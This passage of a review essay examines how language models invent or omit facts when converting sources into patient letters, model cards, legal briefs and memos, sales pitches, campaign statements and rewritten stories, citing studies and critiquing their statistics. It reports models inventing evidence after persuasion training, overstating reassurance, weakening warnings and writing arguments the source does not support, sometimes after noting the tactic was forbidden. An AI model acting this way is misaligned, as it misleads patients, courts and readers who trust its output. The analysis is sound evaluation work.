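Of the 72 safety points, most versions fully covered 56, partly covered 5 and left out 11. Nine of the 11 were explanations, and six concerned preventing complications. A patient might therefore learn what to do, but not why they should do it or what could happen if they don't.

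GPT-4 supplied the information in 207 of the 860 sentences (24.1%). Many of these additions were probably licensed departures, such as a sentence explaining that a kidney biopsy takes a small sample of tissue. But the additions also contained most of the errors. Two clinicians judged 22 of 204 added sentences medically incorrect (10.8%), compared with 9 of the other 583 (1.5%). They did not rate how much harm each error could do, and they had written the discharge letters themselves. The study also did not report how many additions were advice and how many were explanations.

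The letter format may not be why GPT-4 added a quarter of the sentences, since Pu and Demberg's lay summaries also contained many names that did not match the source. Lay summaries of the same discharge letters would have been the right control.

#### Stronger reassurance and weaker warnings

One discharge letter reported that an ultrasound of the pancreas "showed no signs of a mass". In the patient's version, doctors had tested whether the pancreas "has any issues, which it does not". The rewrite ruled out every pancreatic problem when the scan had only found no sign of a mass. A patient who later develops pancreatic symptoms might therefore wait longer before asking for help.

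Warnings could also become weaker. The kidney patient was supposed to learn that drugs such as ibuprofen can damage the kidneys. One sentence conveyed this well, with advice to avoid ibuprofen because it "can impair your kidneys". Another was only about the past. It noted that the painkillers the patient had been taking "may have also strained your kidneys", which on its own gives no reason to avoid them in future. The clinicians counted this second sentence as partly covering the point.

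Eisinger and colleagues did not measure the strength of every warning or reassurance, so these individual cases show that such changes happen but not how often.

#### Do patients understand more?

Patients seem to understand the rewritten letters better. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) gave each of 48 actors trained to play patients one original letter and its rewrite from the earlier study. Each actor read both versions in random order and answered open questions with the letter still on screen. They fully reported 45.7% of the safety points from the rewrites and 38.5% from the originals. The gains were largest for medication and smaller for preventing complications.

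However, the researchers excluded five safety points that GPT-4 had dropped from the rewrites. This is fair for testing how clearly a letter explains its contents, but it leaves out part of the downside of using a rewrite. If readers of the originals had reported those five points as often as the rest, and readers of the rewrites had reported none of them, the rewrites' advantage would shrink from 7.2 percentage points to about 4. The rewrites would still do better if every point counted equally, but a missing drug warning could matter more than several well-understood appointments.

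Other studies found larger gains. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, tested unedited GPT-4 rewrites of fictional Italian letters. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the rewrite and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the median was 4 out of 6 with the rewrite and 3 with the original. The two versions scored nearly the same on a standard Italian readability formula, so the gains probably came from organization and explanation, which such formulas don't measure.

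Two doctors on that team found no unsupported content in the rewrites, compared with 24.1% in the Tübingen study by Eisinger's team. Different definitions may explain the gap. The Italian prompt asked for explicit explanations, which the doctors may not have counted as unsupported, whereas the Tübingen study counted everything that GPT-4 added.

2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* reports similar benefits from a study by Kumar and colleagues. Readers scored 1.2 points higher on four multiple-choice questions after reading GPT-4's versions of the summaries. Only 553 of the 1,039 people enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. The result also shows the effect of good rewrites, because the researchers had picked the prompts that gave the most readable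 and comprehensive versions.

Errors matter more when patients understand the text better, because patients have little chance of spotting them. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, patients who read about simple cases trusted the AI summaries about as much as the radiologists' reports. Eisinger and colleagues concluded that a medical professional still has to review each letter. The protocol for two newer trials, *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, requires a quick check for obvious errors and unsafe omissions before a patient sees the text. To notice a missing warning, the reviewer needs to compare the text with the original.

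### Does an empty slot invite invention?

Clinical notes have fixed headings, and an empty section looks like an oversight. A model might make up content to fill it, much as NotebookLM's hosts invented quotations from an empty document when their template called for them.

The best evidence comes from outside medicine. A *model card* is a document that describes a machine learning model, including its training data, intended users and limits. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to move the contents of 48 existing cards into a standard template. They instructed the model not to add new content and to write "Not available." wherever the original card lacked the information.

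The model kept a median of 93.8% of the information per card, but the researchers found invented or misinterpreted content in 147 subsections, about a tenth of the total. The table compares how many corrected cards had nothing under a heading with how many had needed invented or misinterpreted content removed or fixed.

| Subsection | Empty (of 48) | Invented or misinterpreted (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
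| Intended users | 14 | 15 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Motivation for training data | 17 | 8 |
| Motivation for evaluation data | 29 | 7 |
| Contact | 27 | 1 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 1 |
| Citation | 14 | 0 |

Emptiness alone does not explain why the model invented content. Almost no card had anything to put under decision thresholds, and the model nearly always left that subsection blank. Across all 32 subsections in the study, those that were empty more often had slightly fewer inventions (a correlation of about −0.3).

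Anyone could guess a reasonable answer for each of the troublesome headings. The model listed "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" as intended users of models whose cards named only some of these groups or none. It also inferred reasons for choosing a dataset from features such as a model's size. A contact address or a numerical threshold is much harder to guess. In ten cards, the model also copied the template's description of what belonged under ethical considerations into that section.

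Toma and colleagues consider most of these additions vague and low-risk. An invented motive can still mislead, because readers will take it as the developers' own explanation. The totals also don't separate inventions that filled an empty section from those that lengthened a sparse one. To isolate the template's effect, the researchers would have needed to rewrite the same cards without the headings.

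They also had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write cards from papers and other files, and allowed it to answer "Insufficient information". A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of 48 cards. In the rest, about 23% of the errors were unsupported inferences, while 60% misreported a cited source, often by getting a number wrong. Letting the model leave a slot empty does little to prevent misreported sources.

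Clinical notes have many fields that a model can easily fill by guessing, such as a likely diagnosis, a normal general appearance or a sensible follow-up. The printed SOAP note contains all three. Asgari and colleagues' better prompts let GPT-4 mark a problem's status as "unknown", and one let it omit sections the transcript had no information for. The researchers changed other instructions at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to these options alone. One added instruction worked against them by telling the model always to document whether the patient had drug allergies. If nobody had mentioned allergies, the model could easily guess "none", which would be dangerous.

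## Case files turned into legal arguments and memos

Language models rarely invent facts when they write a legal argument from material that supports one. When the material doesn't support an argument, they often write one anyway and invent many more facts. In one experiment, GPT-4o added fewer than one false fact for every hundred true ones when the material supported an argument, and about twelve when it didn't. Omissions are harder to judge in a legal argument than in a patient's letter, because an advocate's job includes leaving some things out.

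### What an advocate may leave out

Lawyers turn the same case file into objective memos and briefs. They write a memo to tell a colleague or client how strong the case is, so it has to cover the facts that hurt the client. A brief is meant to persuade a judge to rule for one side. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) contrasts briefs with court opinions, in which the court weighs several considerations and presents the outcome as their natural result.

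The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow in some form, limit what a brief can say and leave out. A lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must disclose binding legal authority that goes directly against the client's position if the other side has not. Lawyers have no similar general duty to volunteer harmful facts, because the opposing lawyer can present those. If the other side isn't at the hearing, no one else can present them, so the lawyer must disclose all the material facts.

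Suppose a leak ruined a tenant's computer, and the file shows that the landlord had told the tenant a week earlier to move it. A memo should mention the landlord's warning. The tenant's brief may leave it for the landlord to raise, but may not state that the landlord gave no warning. "The leak came without warning" is harder to classify, because it could be true of the leak and still mislead the judge about whether the landlord warned the tenant. It comes close to the kind of omission that the official comments on the model rules of professional conduct treat as equivalent to a false statement.

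What an advocate is allowed to leave out therefore depends partly on whether there is an opponent, and someone who asks a chatbot for a persuasive memo may not have one.

Scoring briefs for persuasiveness can also reward unfaithful writing. Woo and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini grade section headings for US Supreme Court briefs. GPT-4o's headings averaged 4.3 out of 5 and the lawyers' own 3.4, and one common complaint about the lawyers' headings was unpersuasive phrasing. A heading can become more persuasive by overstating the section beneath it, so a high score doesn't show that it is faithful. (Training a model to win over an audience could create the same problem.)

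### Arguments from a list of factors

Invention and omission are easiest to count when the source is a list. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, used 26 *factors*, standard fact patterns that each help one side in a US trade secret dispute. "Agreed not to disclose" helps the plaintiff, who accuses someone of misusing the secret. "Disclosure in a public forum" helps the defendant. The researchers generated sets of three cases, one current and two earlier, with about a dozen factors per case. Eight models then wrote an argument in three steps:

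1. The plaintiff cites an earlier case that the plaintiff won and points to factors it shares with the current case.
2. The defendant explains how that case differs and cites the other earlier case, which the defendant won.
3. The plaintiff explains how the defendant's case differs.

GPT-4.1 listed the factors that each argument attributed to each case. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of factors in the three lists, *U* is the number the argument attributed correctly, and *H* is the number it attributed to a case that did not have them:

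share used = *U* / *N*

invention rate = *H* / *N*

Attributing a real factor to a case that lacks it counts as invention. GPT-4o did this once, when it wrote that the defendant in an earlier case knew the information was confidential.

In another 30 sets, the current case had no factors in common with either earlier case. The prompt required the models to say so in a fixed phrase and stop. The table gives the results and adds a column, not in the paper, for the share of cited factors that were wrong, *H* / (*U* + *H*).

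| Model | Invented per 100 real factors | Real factors used | Cited factors that were wrong | Correctly declined (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85% | 0.4% | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6 | 78% | 4.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 8.6 | 73% | 10.6% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6 | 69% | 4.9% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 65% | 10.5% | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.3 | 61% | 11.9% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0 | 54% | 5.3% | 15 |
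| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 42% | 6.7% | 0 |

The paper reports the first column as accuracy, ranging from 91% to nearly 100%. This makes models that cite few factors look more accurate than they are. GPT-4o-mini invented only 3.1 factors for every hundred in the lists, but about one in fifteen of the factors it cited was wrong.

The share of factors used probably makes the models look worse than they are, because most of them had to fit all three steps into 500 tokens. A follow-up, *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025), doubled that limit and gave each case only four to six factors. GPT-4o-mini then used 77% of the factors and Maverick used 93%.

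Neither study measured whether models slant their selection, because the formula gives every unused factor the same weight. Llama 3 8B, writing for the plaintiff, left out a shared factor that would have helped the plaintiff. The omission weakened the argument, but an honest advocate could have made the same mistake. Detecting slant would require counting separately how often each side omits the facts that hurt it.

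#### When no argument is available

In the follow-up, Zhang and Ashley tested how faithful a model stays when it has no basis for an argument. They ran 90 sets in which the cases shared relevant factors and 90 in which they shared none. They also tested a version with two reviewing agents. One checked each argument against the lists and could instruct the writer to stop, and the other polished the wording.

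| Model | Invented per 100, shared factors | Invented per 100, no shared factors | Same, with review | Correctly declined, without → with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 0% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 21.9 | 8.3 | 0% → 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6% → 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 0% → 42% |

In one set of cases with nothing in common, GPT-4o-mini wrote in its argument for the defendant that the current case and an earlier one both involved disclosure in a public forum. The current case did not, so the argument in effect included a false claim that the plaintiff had revealed its own secret.

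GPT-4o declined 26 of 30 impossible tasks in the first study and none of 90 in the second. The second study used shorter lists and a different signal for stopping, but neither paper explains the reversal, so the figures are not a reliable guide to how GPT-4o would treat a real file.

The rise in invention resembles the fake quotations that NotebookLM's hosts read from an empty document, since both genres required something the source did not contain. But comparing unrelated cases may be error-prone in any format. The right control would be a neutral memo on the same three cases, which could state that they have nothing in common. Real case files also contain prose, disputed evidence and irrelevant detail, which these lists leave out.

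### Memos that adopt the client's view

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models on a more realistic task. Each model interviewed a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. The researchers based the clients on 461 Chinese and US court cases. For each case, they wrote two versions of the facts, one as the client believed them and one as they appeared in the court record. The model could learn about the case only from the client.

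A panel of model judges scored how well the interview supported the memo's facts and inferences. GPT-5.5 scored 0.934 out of 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.873 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.741. GPT-5.5 also scored highest for legal reasoning, but with only 0.562.

The reasoning score compares the memo with a court record the model was never given, and it depends on whether the model asked the right questions, so the gap does not measure unfaithfulness. But two of the memos show how the client's view can shape a document that should be objective.

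The first concerned a dispute over performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the judges found support for every claim in its memo. But it based the memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first establishing whether a contract or policy promised the bonus at all, and it scored zero on the legal issues. The memo was close to a brief for the client, which checking its individual claims could not reveal, though measuring its emphasis might.

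In the second, a client gave short, evasive answers about an online report and a photograph. Kimi K2.6 strengthened the case by treating the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable, though both points were unknown. This change of strength would matter even in an advocate's brief, because the client had not supplied those facts.

A model can also fail by giving the client's statements too little weight. The drafting prompt in *PLawBench* (2026) includes a warning that these statements may contain errors. The warning is sensible in legal work, as long as the model flags suspected errors instead of silently correcting the client's account.

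### Details that seem to follow from a fact

*In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested whether a model adds facts when it repairs a layperson's legal text. The researchers wrote fifteen flawed texts, five each for a complaint about a rented apartment, a sale contract and an employment contract. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o asked questions about what was missing, the researchers answered, and the model wrote a corrected document. They found no hallucinations in any of the fifteen.

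The researchers counted a hallucination only if the document introduced "an entirely new fact". They did not count details that followed directly from a stated fact, such as financial damage from the loss of a laptop, because they considered filling in such details a normal part of drafting an argument.

One tenant wrote only that a leak had ruined a computer. GPT-4o described the computer as "an essential item for both my personal and professional activities" and added claims of financial loss and significant inconvenience. A ruined computer implies some financial loss, but the tenant never mentioned using it for work. That is an invented detail by the definition used here, and it could affect a claim for lost earnings. Lauritsen and Westermann concede that the passage could count as embellishment, but they still give the apartment letters a perfect score in their table.

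The sale contract in the paper has a similar problem. The seller had written that the buyer would pick up the car on December 20, 2024, and none of the follow-up questions was about the date of sale. The finished contract gives December 20 as the date of both the sale and the contract. Those dates may be right, but the seller never stated them.

Stricter checking creates the opposite problem: it flags faithful statements as errors. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), researchers reviewed 25 statements that a model judge had marked as unsupported by the supplied Canadian legal documents. About 40% were not real errors. For example, the judge had flagged a statement that outcomes varied from case to case, which was a fair synthesis of documents with different outcomes.

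A better rule separates conclusions from evidence. A judge who reads "The landlord should pay for the computer" in a claim letter will treat it as argument, so a model may add a conclusion like this. But the judge will assume that the tenant supplied evidence such as "I use the computer for work", so the model should ask the tenant before adding it. This rule handles both examples above, but not every phrase. If a tenant writes "I called twice and nobody came", and the letter says that the landlord "ignored" the calls, the word is a conclusion that also implies the landlord received them. Annotators will disagree about words like this, so legal studies should count such inferences separately, as the audit of rehabilitation reports did.

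### Real authority, unsupported conclusion

Much of the public attention has gone to invented court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. These are mostly errors about the law, not about the file the model received. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of error, with separate categories for inventing a case's facts and for leaving out important ones.

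Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position: Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that checking whether a citation exists misses the deeper problem of claims that lack *warrant*, meaning support from legal authority. To provide warrant, the authority must exist, support the specific claim, apply to the situation, be current and have the legal force the text gives it.

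In one example, a person who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day rule for ordinary civil cases would be wrong, but it would pass a check that the rule exists and is relevant.

Law may be too contested for anyone to apply this test consistently, since experts who disagree about what a precedent supports will also disagree about whether a claim is warranted. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that annotators should record the disagreement, and that a model should get credit for reporting it and lose credit for presenting one side as settled. This works well for a memo, which can call a question unsettled, but less well for a brief, because the two sides are often fighting over how far a precedent reaches.

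They do allow a brief to argue for a change in the law if it states the current law accurately, marks the change as an argument and discloses contrary authority. But annotators would still have to agree on what counts as contrary. The pilot can't show whether they would agree, since the researchers wrote all 18 test answers themselves and leave double annotation of real model outputs to future work.

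Facts in a file can fail to support a conclusion in the same way. In the performance-pay dispute, a line on a pay slip was real and relevant but did not by itself establish that the employer had promised a bonus.

### Developers' rules on one-sided writing

A user who asks for a brief wants one-sided text, so developers have to decide whether writing it makes a model dishonest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' values, applies its honesty rules to *sincere* assertions, meaning claims the model puts forward as true in its own voice. Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay on request, because the essay's assertions are *performative*, meaning both sides know they don't express Claude's own view. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's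 advocate as an example of performative assertion. When Claude speaks for itself, it should not create a false impression, even with true statements.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, addresses selection through a rule against steering users. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, which covers an earlier version, explains that a model may not steer users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives. If a user asks about climate policy, for instance, the model should give both economic and environmental arguments. The concern is a model that appears neutral while pushing an agenda. A lawyer who asks for the plaintiff's best argument has chosen the side openly, so the rule gives the model little reason to refuse. (These are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its released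 models do not yet fully meet them.)

Both approaches deal well with the user who requested the argument, but they leave open whether the text may mislead other readers. A judge knows that a brief is advocacy and will hear from the other side, but a councillor who receives the Tarnley memo may never see an opposing one. If the memo is performative, the model has not lied to the person who requested it, but it may still be wrong to report the 12% rise in ridership without saying that there was no comparison town.

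A model may also misread an unclear request. A client who asks for "a memo about my case" probably wants candid advice, in which case the honesty rules for sincere assertions should apply. If the model writes a brief instead, the client may go to court because of an argument that was never meant as an assessment of the case.

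## Factual texts turned into sales pitches, speeches and posts

Sellers, politicians and people who post for attention can measure which version of a text wins an audience, so they have a reason to train language models on those versions. Before any such training, small models in the main experiment added numbers missing from the source to 2% to 8% of their campaign statements and posts. Training usually raised these rates, but by about three percentage points at most. In a later experiment that trained models more intensively to persuade, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Neither study included summaries for comparison, so they show only how training affects faithfulness within each genre.

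### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes models misleading in *Moloch's Bargain*. Their experiment also tests genre conversion, because every message starts from a factual source. The models turned descriptions of electronics on Amazon into one-paragraph sales pitches, biographies of candidates for the US Congress into short campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts written to get likes. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. All three prompts included an instruction to stay true to the source.

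The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small and openly available. For each training source, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom commented on the two messages and chose one. (The sample personalities include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.)

El and Zou used these choices in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing message and trains the model to produce the winner, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what all 20 audience members said about the two messages:

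loss = −log *P*(winner | source) − Σ log *P*(comment | source, both messages)

*P* is the probability the model assigns to a text, and the sum covers the 20 comments. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

The audience saw the two messages but not the source, so it could not tell a real figure from an invented one. If a message won because of an invented detail, the model learned to write more messages like it.

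### What counted as misleading

GPT-4o checked each message with *probes*, yes-or-no questions that were each about one kind of harm. Only the disinformation probe directly compared the message with its source, and it flagged any quantitative claim that the source did not contain. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

This probe misses any invention that isn't a number. It would flag a post claiming that ridership in Tarnley rose 20%, but not one claiming that free fares filled the buses. It would also flag a correct figure that came from the model's training data rather than the source text.

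The misrepresentation probe for sales pitches is harder to interpret. El and Zou give the example of a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But the probe is worded to detect pitches that recommend, justify or play down unfair or deceptive business conduct, rather than pitches that depart from the description. The other two probes test for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and would flag a campaign statement that repeated a slogan from the candidate's biography.

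Human annotators checked 20 messages per probe. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four of the probes and on 16 for unsafe encouragement.

The table shows the share of test messages each probe flagged, averaged over three runs of the probe, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Text and probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
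| Pitches: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Campaign statements: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Campaign statements: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
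| Posts: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Posts: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

### What the models did before training

The "untrained" column shows the models' results when they were prompted for the genre but not trained to win. Qwen put a new number in about 17 of 1,024 posts and Llama in about 80. These rates aren't comparable to Vectara's for summaries because this probe covers only numbers.

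The choice of model mattered more than the training. Even after training with text feedback, Qwen added numbers to fewer posts than Llama did before any training.

### What training added

The clearest effect is in Qwen's posts, where text feedback raised the number containing invented figures from about 17 to 49. This is the only increase in the table too large to put down to chance, if each message counts as an independent trial. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate in sales pitches by more than half, but only from about 9 pitches to 15. The probe also varies between runs, flagging 7 of the untrained model's pitches in one and 10 in another.

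By contrast, text feedback made Llama's posts more popular with the simulated audience, while the number with invented figures fell from about 80 to 57.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not. Qwen's disinformation rate in posts started at 2.70%, then rose to 4.79% with text feedback but fell to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning.

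The repeat also shows how much these rates vary by chance. Untrained Llama's disinformation rate for posts was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second, even though the audience can't influence a model before training. That difference is nearly as large as the drop after training, so Llama's improvement may not be real either.

### Why the headline percentages mislead

According to the paper's abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures are for Qwen's posts after text feedback, but they use different units. The 188.6% is a relative increase, equal to 3.1 percentage points. The 7.5% is already in percentage points, since the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one and 50% would be a tie. In percentage points, the rise in disinformation was less than half the gain in engagement, though the abstract's figures make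 it look 25 times as large.

El and Zou report that disinformation in posts increased by an average of 71.1% across both models and both training methods. But the average share of posts with invented numbers rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%, a relative increase of 11%. The first figure is larger mostly because it averages relative changes and Qwen started from a low rate.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. That rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The Qwen model with those increases gained only 2.4 points in vote share.

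These figures have drawn little public criticism. In October 2025, a commenter on Language Log's post *"Moloch's bargain"?* mocked their "spurious precision". El and Zou repeated the percentages, again without base rates, in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Real shoppers and the instruction to stay truthful

To test whether the gains carried over to real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from untrained Llama and the other from Llama after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated shoppers. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

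This test shows that the trained pitches were more persuasive, but not that misrepresentation made them so. The probe flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49, so people who chose the rest must have liked something else about them.

The instruction to stay true to the source did not prevent the increases, since it was in every prompt before and after training. But no version of the experiment left it out, so the results can't show how much it helped. (OpenAI's fine-tuning service did block one of the tasks. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini, it rejected the election data but allowed the pitches and posts.)

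### Prosecutors who invent evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. Their study differs in task, training and measure, but it also gives the model a fixed source. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each reduced to a list of evidence. The model plays the prosecutor and makes three arguments to a juror, played by a larger model, who gives a probability of guilt after each one.

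The researchers trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from those that score best:

reward = final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + 0.1 × format score

The format score checks only the layout of the answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the evidence is real, although the prompt includes the instruction "Be honest about what you present."

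When a sceptical juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trial took place before the First World War.

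A claim counts as invented only if it introduces a specific person, object, document, date or number that is missing from both the evidence and the background to the case. Weak inferences and distorted evidence don't count. Even by this fairly strict definition, the untrained models invented about one piece of evidence per trial. This fits the earlier finding that models writing legal arguments sometimes make up facts without any training to persuade.

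The models also invented more claims in two tasks they hadn't been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The larger model's invented claims more than doubled in these tasks. The house task is close to El and Zou's sales pitches, since a seller has to use a short list of the house's features to interest a buyer.

Several things could explain why this effect is so much larger than El and Zou's. Reinforcement learning repeatedly rewards whatever works, whereas El and Zou's models made one pass through a fixed set of winning messages. The smaller model also invented evidence more often after training with the sceptical juror (in nearly every trial) than with a neutral one (in 73% of trials). Most importantly, the juror is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is "always true", whereas real jurors would hear from the defence and real buyers can visit the house.

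#### Did the models know they were inventing?

Wei and colleagues took claims that the models had invented and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. The more training a model had received, the more often it accepted the same false claims. Models also made more mistakes when the question interrupted their role as prosecutor than when it was asked separately. The researchers conclude that models fail to recognize some of their inventions as false, so those inventions are not deliberate deception.

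That helps explain why an instruction to be honest is a weak safeguard, since a model can't apply it to claims it wrongly takes to be in the source. It is only part of the explanation, because the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it. Penalizing misleading and coercive tactics during training more than halved their use, but it limited the gains in persuasion and reduced coercion more than distortion.

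### Accuracy when there is no source

The largest study of persuasion training, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), measures factual accuracy instead of faithfulness. In the study, 19 models, given no source document, tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of their 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

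Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. In one, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. In the other, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
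|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Only the method that increased persuasion reduced accuracy, and the loss was small. Prompts affected accuracy more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 factual claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Of those claims, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Across the study, this prompt was also the most persuasive of the eight they tried.

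#### Do false claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that false claims are more convincing. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, but inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of trying to say more. The researchers also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This result is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

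In Wei and colleagues' trials, by contrast, inventing or distorting evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief, as was ordinary logical argument. This is a correlation, from a simulated juror who had been told to trust the evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were real people, who could doubt what they heard.

If persuasion depends on the number of facts, a model under pressure to say more than a short source contains has to repeat itself or invent facts. For example, a product description with six facts can't supply a pitch with twenty. Nobody has tested this directly, but El and Zou's experiment could do so by comparing pitches based on long and short product descriptions.

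### Misleading with true statements

These experiments mostly count what models add or distort. They don't measure what models leave out, so a pitch that omits a product's main drawback could pass every probe. Before these studies, Jones and Bergen (2024) warned in their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that rewarding persuasion could lead models to find new ways to exploit readers. They also noted that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when a speaker chooses which facts to present.

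Wei and colleagues allow persuasion to be quite selective. Their prosecutor is supposed to choose which evidence to reveal, and their list of acceptable tactics includes emphasizing only the positive or negative side of something. The Tarnley memo would probably count as acceptable persuasion under these rules, although it omits the fact that the trial had no comparison town.

Some systems are designed to persuade mainly by choosing which facts to include. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes AI Realtor, which writes advertisements for houses. One component predicts which of a house's features are worth marketing, and another matches the advertisement to the buyer's preferences. This should reduce the need to invent features, but it gives the system more control over emphasis. For example, a buyer who cares about the garden might read an accurate advertisement that never mentions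 the railway line behind the house.

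## Personal narratives, essays and letters rewritten for style

A request to improve a text's style gives a language model little reason to invent facts, but the model often changes how certain the writer sounds, how present the writer is in the text, and sometimes what the writer concludes. Most studies of this keep the genre fixed, so they show how much rewriting alone can change. In one that also compares genres, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed how certain scientific findings sounded in 48% of cases when it paraphrased them and in 75% when it rewrote the same findings as news. Simplifying medical findings for patients usually had the opposite effect.

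### Personal stories

For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen used 300 stories, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit posts and oral-history interviews. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story with three prompts. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third was just to rewrite it.

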